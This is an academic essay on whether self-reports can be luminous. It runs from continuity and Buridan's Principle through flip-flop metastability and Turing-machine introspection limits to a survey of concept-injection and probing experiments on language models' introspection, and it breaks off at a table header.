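Part of the argument survives without any mention of knowledge. Suppose that a reporter answers yes or no to the question whether some quantity x is at least 0, and let p(x) be the probability that it says yes. Suppose also that p is continuous, so that it has no sudden jumps. Then the reporter cannot be right with a probability above one half both at the boundary and arbitrarily close to it on the other side:

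1. At 0 the right answer is yes, so suppose that p(0) is above 1/2.
2. Because p is continuous, there is some distance d such that p(x) is above 1/2 whenever x is within d of 0.
3. Between −d and 0 the right answer is no, but the reporter says yes more than half the time. So it is right less than half the time.

Greater accuracy at the boundary means lower accuracy just below it. A reporter that is right 95 per cent of the time at 0 is right only about 5 per cent of the time just below 0. Letting it answer "not sure" does not help, because to be right more than half the time at 0 it must still say yes more than half the time there, and therefore also just below 0, where yes is wrong.

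This result concerns accuracy, and deriving a limit on knowledge from it would still require safety. The distance d could also be very small. But accuracy on both sides of the boundary is possible only if p jumps there or x never takes a value close to it, and computers seem to allow both.

### Copying a bit

A program can copy one bit of a *register*, a small piece of computer memory, and report whether the bit is 1. The bit has only two values, so no series of small steps leads from 1 to 0, and the argument does not apply to the condition that the bit is 1. In the fixed-margin model, the program is like someone watching a clock whose hand can stop only at 0, 10, 20 and so on.

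The hardware does change gradually. If 0 volts represents a 0 and 5 volts represents a 1, the voltage passes through every value in between when the bit changes. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport 1984) explains why this does not normally matter. The voltage of a settled bit lies in one of two separate ranges, and the computer never reads the register while the voltage is between them. Even if the copying circuit responds continuously to voltage, its response changes from 0 to 1 at voltages it never has to read.

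One could object that when the voltage has just risen far enough to count as a 1, the program cannot yet read it, so the bit is 1 and the program is not in a position to know that. To avoid this, we have to say that the bit has a value only at the times when the computer may read it. This restricts the claim, but not arbitrarily, since the voltage at other times doesn't affect what the program does.

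The register and the copy are separate and connected only by a wire, but small mismatches between them are excluded because the two possible values are well separated. Defenders of luminosity appealed to a constitutive connection between feelings and beliefs to exclude small mismatches, but no such connection is needed here.

Copying sometimes introduces errors. Suppose electrical noise turns a 0 into a 1 once in every 10¹⁵ copies. If a case with such an error counts as similar, the program's true report that the bit is 1 is unsafe. The low probability of error doesn't by itself make the report safe, since the pessimist with the lottery ticket was also very unlikely to be wrong. Srinivasan assumes that similar cases involve similar methods of forming beliefs, so one might say that a corrupted copy results from a different method. That is plausible if a stray particle hits the circuit, but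 less so for ordinary noise, which affects every copy slightly.

If such errors count, the program never knows that the bit is 1, but by the same standard no imperfect process, including good eyesight, gives knowledge. This general scepticism has nothing to do with boundaries. The program is equally reliable every time it reads a 1, whereas Anna makes more errors as she approaches the point where she stops feeling cold. The program can also reduce errors by making three copies of the bit and taking the majority value. If each copy is wrong one time in a million, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion.

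A harder question is whether a copy is a belief at all. A photocopier makes accurate copies, but nobody thinks it knows what is on the page. *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) defines a machine's knowledge by how its state correlates with the state of its environment, so a machine can know something without storing any sentences. By that standard, the copy is knowledge. But if correlation is enough, the original value in the register would seem to count as knowledge of itself even before the program copies it, since everything correlates perfectly with itself.

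Williamson's account of belief as reliance on a premise is more demanding. A copied bit comes closer to meeting it if the program uses the bit in many different decisions. If a bit used in this way is still not a belief, the register is no counterexample to Williamson, because luminosity concerns what a subject can know. It would still be a self-report that loses no accuracy near a boundary.

### Where the input is continuous

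Many of the things a computer measures, such as sound or temperature, vary continuously, so a circuit has to turn a continuous voltage into a 0 or a 1. Lamport argues that no device can be guaranteed to make such a decision within any fixed time. He calls this Buridan's Principle, after the philosopher associated with the story of an ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay.

The bales are at 0 and 1, and Aₜ(x) is the ass's position at time t if it starts at x. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1. If the ass's position at time t varies continuously with its starting point, then from some starting points it is still between the bales at time t. This holds however large t is, so from some starting points the ass starves without deciding between the bales, even though either would do.

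Lamport rejects the common suggestion that the ass should do something specific when it cannot decide, because it would then have to decide whether it can decide. Random jolts do not guarantee a decision either. A jolt can knock a ball off a knife edge, but if the ball's starting position is itself random, the jolt is as likely to keep it balanced as to make it fall. Noise can therefore stop someone from deliberately starving the ass, but the ass could still starve by chance.

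Lamport gives an example in which a quantum measurement can fail to give an answer within a fixed time, even though measuring an electron's spin gives either "up" or "down". His device reads a bit by sending an electron past magnets towards one of two detectors. To get an answer in time, one has to confine the electron to a limited region at the start. This makes its speed uncertain, so it may pass between the detectors because it is going too fast for the magnets to deflect it properly. He offers this as an example, not a general proof.

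In *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, Lamport and Palais (2017) derive the principle mathematically from the assumption that a device behaves continuously. No experiment could verify this assumption about the physical world, because every measurement has finite precision. Nor could an experiment show that a decision takes unlimited time. But the practical prediction, that decisions occasionally take far longer than usual, is easier to test. According to Lamport, a cleverly designed circuit can find inputs that delay a decision for milliseconds when it normally takes less than a microsecond.

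This happens in *flip-flops*, circuits that store a bit by settling into one of two stable states. If the input changes just as the clock tells the flip-flop to sample it, the flip-flop can become *metastable*, hovering between the two. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, compares it to a golf ball resting on top of a hump. The difference between two voltages in the circuit starts at some value V₀ and grows exponentially:

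V = V₀ × exp(t/τ),

where τ is a time that depends on the circuit. The flip-flop therefore takes τ × ln(V₁/V₀) to reach V₁, the difference at which it has settled. The smaller V₀ is, the longer this takes, and from exactly zero it would take for ever.

Engineers deal with this by waiting before they use the result. Let T₀ be the length of the risky period around each clock tick, f_c the number of ticks per second and f_d the number of times the input changes per second. The average time between failures then follows in three steps:

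1. An input change falls in a risky period with probability T₀ × f_c, so the flip-flop can become metastable T₀ × f_c × f_d times a second.
2. The probability that a metastable flip-flop is still undecided after a time t is exp(−t/τ).
3. Multiplying these gives the number of failures per second, so the average time between failures is exp(t/τ) / (T₀ × f_c × f_d).

Suppose that τ is 50 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), T₀ is 100 picoseconds, the clock ticks a billion times a second and the input changes 100 million times a second. The flip-flop can then become metastable ten million times a second, but a short wait makes a great difference:

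| Waiting time, in nanoseconds | Average time between failures |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 milliseconds |
| 1 | 49 seconds |
| 1.5 | 12 days |
| 2 | 750 years |

For a faster circuit, with a τ of 10 picoseconds and a risky period of 20 picoseconds, Ginosar calculates that waiting one nanosecond gives an average of 4 × 10²⁹ years between failures. The probability of failure is never zero, but it is too small to matter in practice.

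Waiting produces a definite bit, though not necessarily an accurate one. If the input changes at a bad moment, the new value may appear after one or two clock cycles. Ginosar warns against reading the same input with two of these circuits in parallel, because one may settle on 1 and the other on 0. He describes a spacecraft in which such a disagreement turned on too many units at once and blew up the power supply during testing.

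Exact access to a record does not give exact access to what the record is about. Suppose a program monitors its own chip and stores a 1 if the temperature is at least 80 degrees. It can read the stored bit perfectly, but very close to 80 degrees the bit may depend on sensor noise. The argument about gradual change applies to the condition that the chip is at 80 degrees or more, but not to the condition that the stored bit is 1.

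If brains are continuous in Lamport's sense, his principle also counts against the abrupt drop in confidence that luminosity seemed to require. No mechanism in Anna's brain could make her confidence drop abruptly, within a fixed time, at exactly the point where the strength of her feeling crosses the boundary. If she took longer to decide, her feeling would have changed. Lamport mentions two psychological models of yes-or-no decisions. Both predict that the time needed to decide grows without limit as the stimulus approaches the point where the correct answer changes.

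A defender of a constitutive connection could reply that feeling cold is like the stored bit rather than the temperature, because nothing counts as feeling cold until the brain has settled on a response. But the brain would then settle with the same delays, and at some moments it would be unsettled whether Anna felt cold.

### Conditions that depend on exact numbers

Suppose a program stores its confidence in an answer as a number between 0 and 1, and counts as *uncertain* if and only if that number is below 0.8. In the usual 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 0.8 differ by about 10⁻¹⁶, so the program's confidence can fall in far smaller steps than Anna's feeling of cold. But if the program can read the number, it can correctly determine whether it is uncertain with a single comparison, even at the boundary. A language model may not be able to read such a number.

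Unlike the single bit, this condition changes almost gradually. The argument does not apply to the program because its responses to neighbouring numbers are completely different. Its answer jumps from no to yes exactly where the condition begins to hold, so it resembles the possible creatures that Srinivasan concedes could be luminous. Lamport's principle does not prevent the jump, because the program compares settled bits.

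Exact numbers help only if the condition is a computable function of them and the program has that function. In the example, I stipulated the threshold, but the ordinary word "uncertain" does not come with one. A program could know that its confidence was 0.79 and still not know whether that counted as uncertain.

Being uncertain may also depend on more than one stored number. A program might store a confidence of 0.6 and still act on its answer without ever checking it. If being uncertain is a matter of how a system would behave in many situations, the number is only evidence of whether the program is uncertain. To find out for certain, the program might have to work out what it would do in all those situations.

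A program may have all the relevant data about itself and still be unable to work out whether a condition of this kind holds. For example, no program can predict in every case whether a program will ever withdraw its current answer. A general method for doing this could also work out, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do that. The limit is less absolute for a real computer, because its memory is finite and, if nothing outside interferes, it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state. But even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, which is too many to check one by one.

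### Reports about an earlier state

Copying data takes time. If a program takes one nanosecond to copy a bit, the copy records the bit's value from a nanosecond ago. If that value was 1 and the bit has since changed, a report that the bit *is* 1 will be false, even though the copy was perfect. Luminosity concerns knowledge of one's present state, which a record of the past does not provide.

A program can solve this problem by keeping the register unchanged until it has finished. Ginosar describes a similar method for passing data between parts of a chip with different clocks, in which the sender holds the data steady until the receiver confirms receipt. He warns against synchronising each bit separately, because some bits may arrive a cycle before others. For example, when a four-bit counter goes from 7 to 8, it changes from 0111 to 1000. A reader that combines the new first bit with the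 old remaining three gets 1111, or 15, a number the counter never held.

A program can't keep its data fixed while reporting on it if the report is part of the data. Suppose a program writes its answers in a particular cell, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and is asked whether that cell contains a 0. If it writes 1, the answer is wrong because the cell contains a 1, and if it writes 0, the answer is wrong because the cell does contain a 0. The program could write a correct answer in another cell, but a similar question could then be asked about that cell.

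### Knowing what one does not know

Hyun Song Shin and Williamson studied what a computer can know about its own knowledge. According to Bacharach and Mongin's *Epistemic Logic and the Foundations of Game Theory* (1994), Shin and Williamson considered a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They assumed that its knowledge is *recursively enumerable*, meaning that a program could list everything the machine knows, although the list might never end. The machine starts with some facts and some logic and mathematics, including enough arithmetic for Gödel's incompleteness theorems to apply, and knows whatever follows from what it knows.

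Shin and Williamson found that the logic of such knowledge is a system called S4, which includes the KK principle. But the machine cannot satisfy *negative introspection*, the principle that whoever does not know something knows that they do not know it:

¬Kp → K¬Kp.

A short argument shows why:

1. If negative introspection held, then for every sentence p, either p or "I do not know p" would eventually appear on the list.
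2. By waiting to see which appeared, a program could work out, for any sentence, whether the machine knew it.
3. But no program can do this for a consistent body of knowledge that contains enough arithmetic, and the machine's knowledge is consistent because everything it knows is true.

So the condition of *not* knowing something is not luminous for the machine, even though its data are exact and nothing about it changes gradually. This limit differs from Williamson's margin for error, and making the machine more precise would not remove it.

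The machine's success with the KK principle depends on Shin and Williamson's assumption that when p is on the list, "I know p" is too. A program can easily add the second sentence whenever it adds the first. But if p came from a sensor reading close to a boundary, p may be true only by luck. In that case the machine doesn't know p, and adding "I know p" would add a falsehood. The assumption is therefore safe only if everything on the list is knowledge.

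Other computer scientists attribute more self-knowledge to machines. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) examine an external notion of knowledge, based on the information in a machine's state. This notion can satisfy S5, a stronger logic that includes negative introspection, but they stress that its properties depend on what one assumes about the system. Rosenschein and Kaelbling's definition can also satisfy S5.

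These results do not conflict with Shin and Williamson's, because a machine's state can contain information that the machine cannot extract. Suppose a machine stores a thousand-digit number. Its state determines the number's prime factors, so on an information-based account it knows them, even if it has no practical way to find them. Knowing them in this sense is much weaker than being in a position to know them, so Shin and Williamson's notion is the better guide to whether a machine's states are luminous.

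A machine also does not gain full self-knowledge by storing its own program. According to *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2001), William Reinhardt showed that one cannot expect to formalise the claim "I am a Turing machine, and I know which one". Suppose a machine knew that a certain program listed exactly what the machine knew, and also knew that everything it knew was true. It could then prove that the program would never list a contradiction. But Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. The machine could therefore store and print the whole program, but it could not know that this program generated its knowledge.

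## What experiments show about language models' self-reports

Before asking how precise a language model's self-reports are, we need to know whether they depend on the states they describe. Suppose Anna said every morning that she felt cold, whatever she actually felt. Some of her reports would be true, but it would make no sense to ask how wide her margin for error was, because her feelings would not affect what she said. Language models could have the same problem. They learn from text in which people constantly describe their thoughts and feelings, so a model can produce a fluent self-report that doesn't depend on its internal state.

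### Using a state without reporting it

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and passes the lists through a few dozen layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and other components transform the result. The layer adds its output to the list, and the next layer starts from the sum. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final token into a score for every possible next token, uses the scores to choose one, and repeats the process.

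Later layers therefore receive what earlier layers computed, but the model can use this information without being able to report it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, compare this with the difference between an ordinary computer program, which uses the values in its memory, and a *reflective* program, which can also obtain descriptions of those values. When a language model judges that a film review is hostile, it uses activations that represent the review's tone, but its answer is about the review. A language model has no instruction for copying its activations, as a program has for copying a register. It learns mainly by predicting text, so any ability to describe its activations would have to be a by-product of that training.

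Accuracy alone does not show that a model has this ability. A model may correctly describe itself as a language model only because its developers trained it to. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore sets four criteria for an introspective report:

- *Accuracy*: the report is true.
- *Grounding*: the report depends causally on the state, so a different state would have produced a different report.
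- *Internality*: the influence does not pass through the model's earlier output, which anyone could read.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model internally represents the fact that it is in the state, and does not merely turn the state into words.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Much of the earlier work looked for *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger. You can tell you are hungry without watching yourself, but other people have to infer it from your behaviour.

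Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it did this more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. In 2025, Song and colleagues offered a simpler explanation. They asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. According to Lindsey, they found that models are better at predicting other models that resemble them, and that a model's advantage in predicting itself was no larger than this effect of similarity would predict.

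In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested models without fine-tuning them. In one task, a model had to predict a particular word of its own future answer without writing out any reasoning. Across four tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The objection about similarity applies here too, because a model resembles itself more than any other model does. A model could also predict the word by working out the answer it would give and reading the word off, which would require no representation of its own state.

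Plunkett and colleagues ruled out more of these alternatives. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between goods such as flats or holidays on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each with randomly assigned weights for five features of the goods. The models saw thousands of choices but never the weights. When asked in a fresh conversation how heavily they weighed each feature, the models gave answers that correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. For the original models, without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want could not explain the result. But the training may have stored a fact about the model's preferences that the model later recalled, much as a person can recall that she usually feels cold in the mornings without attending to how she feels today.

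A model's report about its current settings can also rest on public evidence. A model's *temperature* controls how randomly it chooses words, and Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* cites a reply by Song and colleagues, who showed that the model's answer followed the style of the sentence rather than the actual temperature, so any reader could have made the same guess.

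### Injecting a concept

In the experiments on people's pain, nobody could check a report against the feeling itself. Lindsey avoided this problem by creating the internal state that the model had to report. He tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, in three steps:

1. He asked the model to tell him about a word, such as "dust", and recorded its activations at one layer just before it replied. Subtracting the average activations for other words left a *concept vector* for dust.
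2. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
3. From just before the question until the end of the reply, he changed the activations at that layer:

new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector.

A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent reply, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has already begun to write about an injected concept, such as dust, could infer from its own words that something is wrong.

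With 50 randomly chosen words, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other models did worse. None of the nine models reported an injected thought in 100 trials when nothing was injected. Versions trained not to refuse requests sometimes gave many false alarms. Base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as assistants, gave false alarms fairly often, and none of them named injected concepts more often than it gave false alarms.

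Opus 4.1 was best at reporting injected concepts when Lindsey injected them about two thirds of the way through the model, and its success fell sharply at earlier or later layers. With injection in later layers, the model sometimes denied detecting anything, began writing about the concept, and only then reported that something was odd. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. At lower strengths the model usually reported nothing, and at higher ones the concept dominated the reply, which could become gibberish. Even at a good strength, when the injected concept was "ocean", the model might deny detecting a thought but then remark on the calm of the ocean.

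The model detected vectors for abstract nouns such as "justice" most easily. It reported a vector pointing in a random direction only when the vector was at least as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that size it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. The model also did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the rate of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept.

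Two further experiments tested what the model could do with an injected concept. In one, Lindsey injected a word while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy out the sentence. Every model did both well above chance, so the injection had not simply replaced the text. In the other, he forced the model to answer with an arbitrary word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to. Models usually said the word was an accident. Opus 4.1 said more often that it had meant the word if he had injected "bread" before the forced answer, but not if he injected it afterwards. Injection worked best at an earlier layer, a little over halfway through the model, which suggests that different self-reports use different mechanisms.

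Naming the injected concept is weaker evidence than detecting the injection, because adding a vector for dust makes a model likely to write about dust anyway. Morris and Plunkett raise the general worry that an intervention may produce a true report without involving the state the report describes. They consider detection the best existing test against this worry, since a vector for dust has no direct connection with the idea of having been injected.

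### The same test in open models

Outsiders cannot inject vectors into Claude, but two groups repeated the test on models whose weights are public. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts and two of the largest such models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 500 concepts, mainly in Gemma 3 27B.

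| Model | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports an injection when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 20%, counting only replies that name the concept | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3 235B | 4% to 54%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4% to 32%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | About 39% at the chosen layer and strength | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, base version | 40% to 42% | 42% |

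The base version of Gemma, in the last row, reports injections as often as the finished model does. But it reports them just as often when there are none, and these false alarms mean that its reports are not evidence of an injection.

An injection might still make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Lederman and Mahowald used questions closer to the original and found a partial bias. At one layer and strength, Qwen reported in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported an injection into another model as often as into itself. At some layers, however, it reported an injection into itself clearly more often than it gave any of these false answers,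 so the bias explains only part of the effect.

### Tampering or odd input

Singh and colleagues argue that even a real effect may not be introspection. They examined experiments in which researchers sort sentences into groups according to a model's activations, show the model some examples, and ask it to sort new ones. Ji-An and colleagues had taken success at this task as evidence that models monitor their activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input alone, before any layer had processed it, and these matched or outperformed the model. When they used groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the larger group.

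They found the same in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a model had to estimate how strongly its activations favoured a fact it had learned over a false claim in the prompt. For the learned fact, Llama 3 70B put 46 per cent of cases in the right one of three groups, while a classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", got 50 per cent right. For Gemma 3 27B, the model got 48 per cent right and the classifier 57 per cent. The model's success in these tasks is therefore no reason to think it used its activations, although it may have.

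This objection doesn't apply to concept injection, because the input is the same with and without the injection. To test what the model detects, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had passed Lindsey's original test, but they often classified these prompts as injected thoughts. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

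Weatherson's observer sees a leopard but would have mistaken the nearby cheetahs for leopards, so by the safety condition the observer does not know that the animal is a leopard. By the same standard, a model that confuses an unusual prompt with an injected thought does not know that somebody has injected a thought, if such a prompt could easily have occurred. It could still know that something is unusual, since that would be true in both cases.

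Singh and colleagues want more than this. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number in the model was too high, and would be reliable without representing the model's state as its own. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that detecting an anomaly can be introspection. They count a report as introspective if the anomaly is internal and the report is grounded in it, unless the report merely translates the change into an answer.

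A self-report can have a margin for error as long as it is grounded, meaning that it depends on the state it describes. A thermostat does not represent its state as its own, but its reading depends on the temperature and can be wrong near a threshold. The injection experiments provide good evidence that some models' self-reports are grounded, so we can ask how precise those reports are without settling who is right.

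### Detecting a thought without identifying it

Lindsey counts a trial as a success when the model both detects an injection and names the concept. Lederman and Mahowald argue that these are separate abilities, and that detection is insensitive to content. In their experiments, Qwen detected up to 54 per cent of injections but correctly named at most 14 per cent of the concepts at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75 per cent were "apple". Llama's most frequent wrong guess was also "apple", at 21 per cent. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was.

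They then tried to change one ability without the other. Before asking the question, they made the model say the concept word with nothing leading up to it. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by at most 11.4, and it caused no false alarms. In another experiment, correct naming fell sharply when they stopped the injection before the model began its reply. They conclude that the model detects that something is odd and then guesses what it is, while the injected vector keeps pushing it towards the right word. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people often invent explanations for their own responses.

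Whether a model notices an injected thought depends partly on the thought's content. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma detected some injected concepts almost every time, such as "trees" at 97 per cent, and never detected others, such as "monuments". They also found that detecting a concept and naming it relied on largely different mechanisms with a weak overlap, so a model may notice an injected thought without being able to identify it.

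### Tracing the circuits

Macar and colleagues looked for the parts of Gemma that produce these reports. They used *transcoders*, separately trained networks that break a layer's computation into simpler features, and found two groups of features that work in sequence. "Gate" features push the model towards answering no and are most active when there is no disturbance. Many thousands of "evidence carrier" features, located soon after the layer where the injection occurs, respond to disturbances in different directions and suppress the gates. Once the gates' activity is low enough, the model can answer yes.

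Interventions supported this account. When the researchers reset the most important gates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they gave the gates the values they have during an injection but injected nothing, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1 per cent of trials. A single "yes" direction would not explain the results either. For some pairs of concepts, injecting the difference between their vectors triggered detection, and so did injecting its opposite.

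The ability appeared in OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published the model at every stage of training, when the model learned from pairs of answers, one better than the other. Imitating good answers did not produce it. After training on pairs, the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by about 10 percentage points in the published model, and by about 14 when the researchers ran their own version of the training. When they reversed the pairs, false alarms exceeded detections.

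Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". This design used neither transcoders nor yes-or-no questions. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not infer anything from text it had already written. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 per cent of the time.

| Model | Names the right position | Answers "none" when there is no injection |
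|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These averages somewhat overstate the models' performance, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. The results also depended on the labels. When the ten positions were labelled with digits in a random order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13 per cent of the trials without an injection. But accuracy was below chance with random vectors of the same size, so the models were not responding only to the size of the disturbance.

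Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two groups of attention heads. A group of 32 "gate heads" influences whether the model names a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help select which one. When the researchers set the gate heads to their values from an injection at one position and the router heads to their values from an injection at another, the model usually named the router heads' position. When they restored the gate heads to their values without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even though the router heads still carried information about the position.

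### Information that does not reach the report

A state can leave clear traces in a model's activations without affecting what the model reports. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computations of eight models and asked each whether anything had changed. He paired each of these trials with one in which he altered nothing. Across 11,216 pairs, the area under the ROC curve for distinguishing the two sets of answers was 0.5007, where 0.5 means guessing. The models had between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters, while Lederman and Mahowald's have 235 and 405 billion, and Claude's size is not public.

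In the two models studied most closely, a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations, detected the alterations with 95.8 and 75 per cent accuracy. One of these models, Qwen2.5 7B, gave the same answer in every trial that could be scored, but its stated confidence was lower after an alteration, so its confidence carried information about the alterations that its answer did not (area under the curve 0.647).

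These results do not contradict Lindsey's. Ferrara used smaller models and other kinds of alteration, and required answers in a rigid format. Macar and colleagues had found that a rigid format suppressed detection in Gemma 3 27B but not in the much larger Qwen3 235B.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar gap for a state that the researchers call pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, and a classifier could detect it where the answer formed. But the model reported the state no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. The model could therefore act on the state without reporting it, whether or not "pain" is the right name for it.

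Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) caution in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that a report matching the trace does not necessarily mean the model has learned to look inside itself. While OLMo 3 32B read nine sentences, they altered its internal representation of one of them, then compared how often the model and a linear probe could identify which one. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time and the model 11.1 per cent, which is chance. By the end of base training, the figures were 99.1 and 89.6 per cent.

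The probe had an advantage over the model because it learned from 288 labelled examples, while the model had none. But the probe also reached 37.2 per cent in an untrained network with random weights. The way these networks pass information along is therefore enough for a disturbance to leave a trace, and a model could report this trace without being able to inspect anything else. The model's accuracy also fell from 89.6 to 37.7 per cent when the researchers made the same kind of change at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

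Some representations may be harder to put into words than others. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) sought to identify which ones a model can verbalise. Macar and colleagues found that the more directly a concept's vector pointed towards the concept's own word, the further it tended to lie along the direction that separates detected concepts from undetected ones (a correlation of 0.605).

### Training a model to report

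Training can make language models much better at detecting changes to their internal states. Ferrara fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5 7B on 400 alterations and tested it on 100 others. The model identified all 100, with no false alarms in 100 trials. Macar and colleagues report that Rivera and Africa trained a model to detect up to 95.5 per cent of injections of new concepts and name 71.2 per cent of them, also without false alarms.

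Smaller changes also improve detection. Macar and colleagues added one trained vector to Gemma, which raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without false alarms. They also removed the direction in its activations that leads it to refuse requests. At a lower injection strength, this raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, though false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They suggest that training a model to deny having thoughts also makes it deny detecting injected ones. Lederman and Mahowald's data is consistent with this, since the middle layers of Qwen and Llama often favoured yes on trials where the final answer was no.

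Singh and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing an ability the model already had. A trained report can also be accurate for the wrong reason. A model trained to report how active a neuron is may learn to guess this from the text, because the neuron's activity usually correlates with the text. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) addresses this problem by changing the activation while leaving the text alone, so that only a model that uses the activation will continue to answer correctly.

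Luminosity requires that a subject be in a position to know its own state, so a model that could report its state only after fine-tuning does not yet meet the requirement. It is less clear whether a model that needs only instructions does. Macar and colleagues cite an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in which a prompt with accurate information about how introspection might work raised detection from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent. The model's weights did not change, but the prompt gave it new information, so the result does not settle what the model was in a position to know before.

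### What would count as privileged access

Song and colleagues propose a demanding test. A model introspects only if its way of learning about its state is more reliable than any equally cheap method open to an outsider with no special knowledge of the situation. Together with the controls in the later experiments, this suggests four requirements for a convincing demonstration:

- The model's reports change when an experimenter changes the state and leaves the text alone.
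- They distinguish that state from other disturbances that are equally disruptive.
- They are more accurate than the guesses of an observer who sees everything the model has read and written.
- The model has not simply learned this one report by rote, so the ability extends to states and questions outside its training.

Lindsey's experiment meets the first requirement, and its rule about mentioning the concept too early partly meets the third. Zou and colleagues' random vectors address part of the second, but models easily fail it on Singh and colleagues' prompts. The experiments on trained models only partly meet the fourth, because the new cases closely resemble the ones in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. That is fair if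 "access" does not imply that the model represents its states as its own, which no experiment has yet shown.

An outsider who can also read the activations is often better placed than the model to detect the model's states. Ferrara's probes detected alterations that the models could not report, whereas a psychologist has no instrument that measures how cold Anna feels. The models' failures also differ in kind from Anna's. She fails to know that she feels cold only near the point where the feeling ends, but Opus 4.1 misses about four injections in five even at the strength where it detects them most often. To find out whether the models show a boundary effect as well, researchers need to vary the size of a disturbance and ask for graded reports.

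All these disturbances are artificial, and Lindsey notes that models never encounter them in training. A model's ordinary states, such as being unsure of an answer, might be easier to report because reporting them could be useful, or harder because they stand out less. They are also harder to test, because the experimenter must first find out what state the model is in, and the model could guess the state from the text that produced it.

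## How accuracy should fall near a boundary

Suppose a researcher injects a concept into a language model at a strength between 0 and 8 and asks it whether the strength is at least 4. If the model's answer depends on a noisy reading of the strength, as Anna's answers depend on a noisy reading of her feeling, it should make most of its mistakes when the strength is close to 4.

### What a noisy reading predicts

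Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose the model outputs "yes" whenever its reading is at least 4. The three predictions that follow are inferences from the theory, not published results.

- Accuracy should rise smoothly with distance from the boundary. At a distance d, the model is right with probability Φ(d/σ).
- More internal noise should widen the unreliable range. Doubling σ doubles the distance within which the model is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time.
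- Reports about how reliable a report is should fail over a wider range than the report itself.

To derive the last prediction, let σ be 1. The model's answers are then at least 95 per cent reliable only if the strength is at least 1.645 away from 4. When asked whether its answer was that reliable, the model can use only the same reading, so it answers yes if the reading is at least 1.645 away from 4.

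| Distance from the boundary | Right about the strength | Right about whether that answer was reliable |
|---|---|---|
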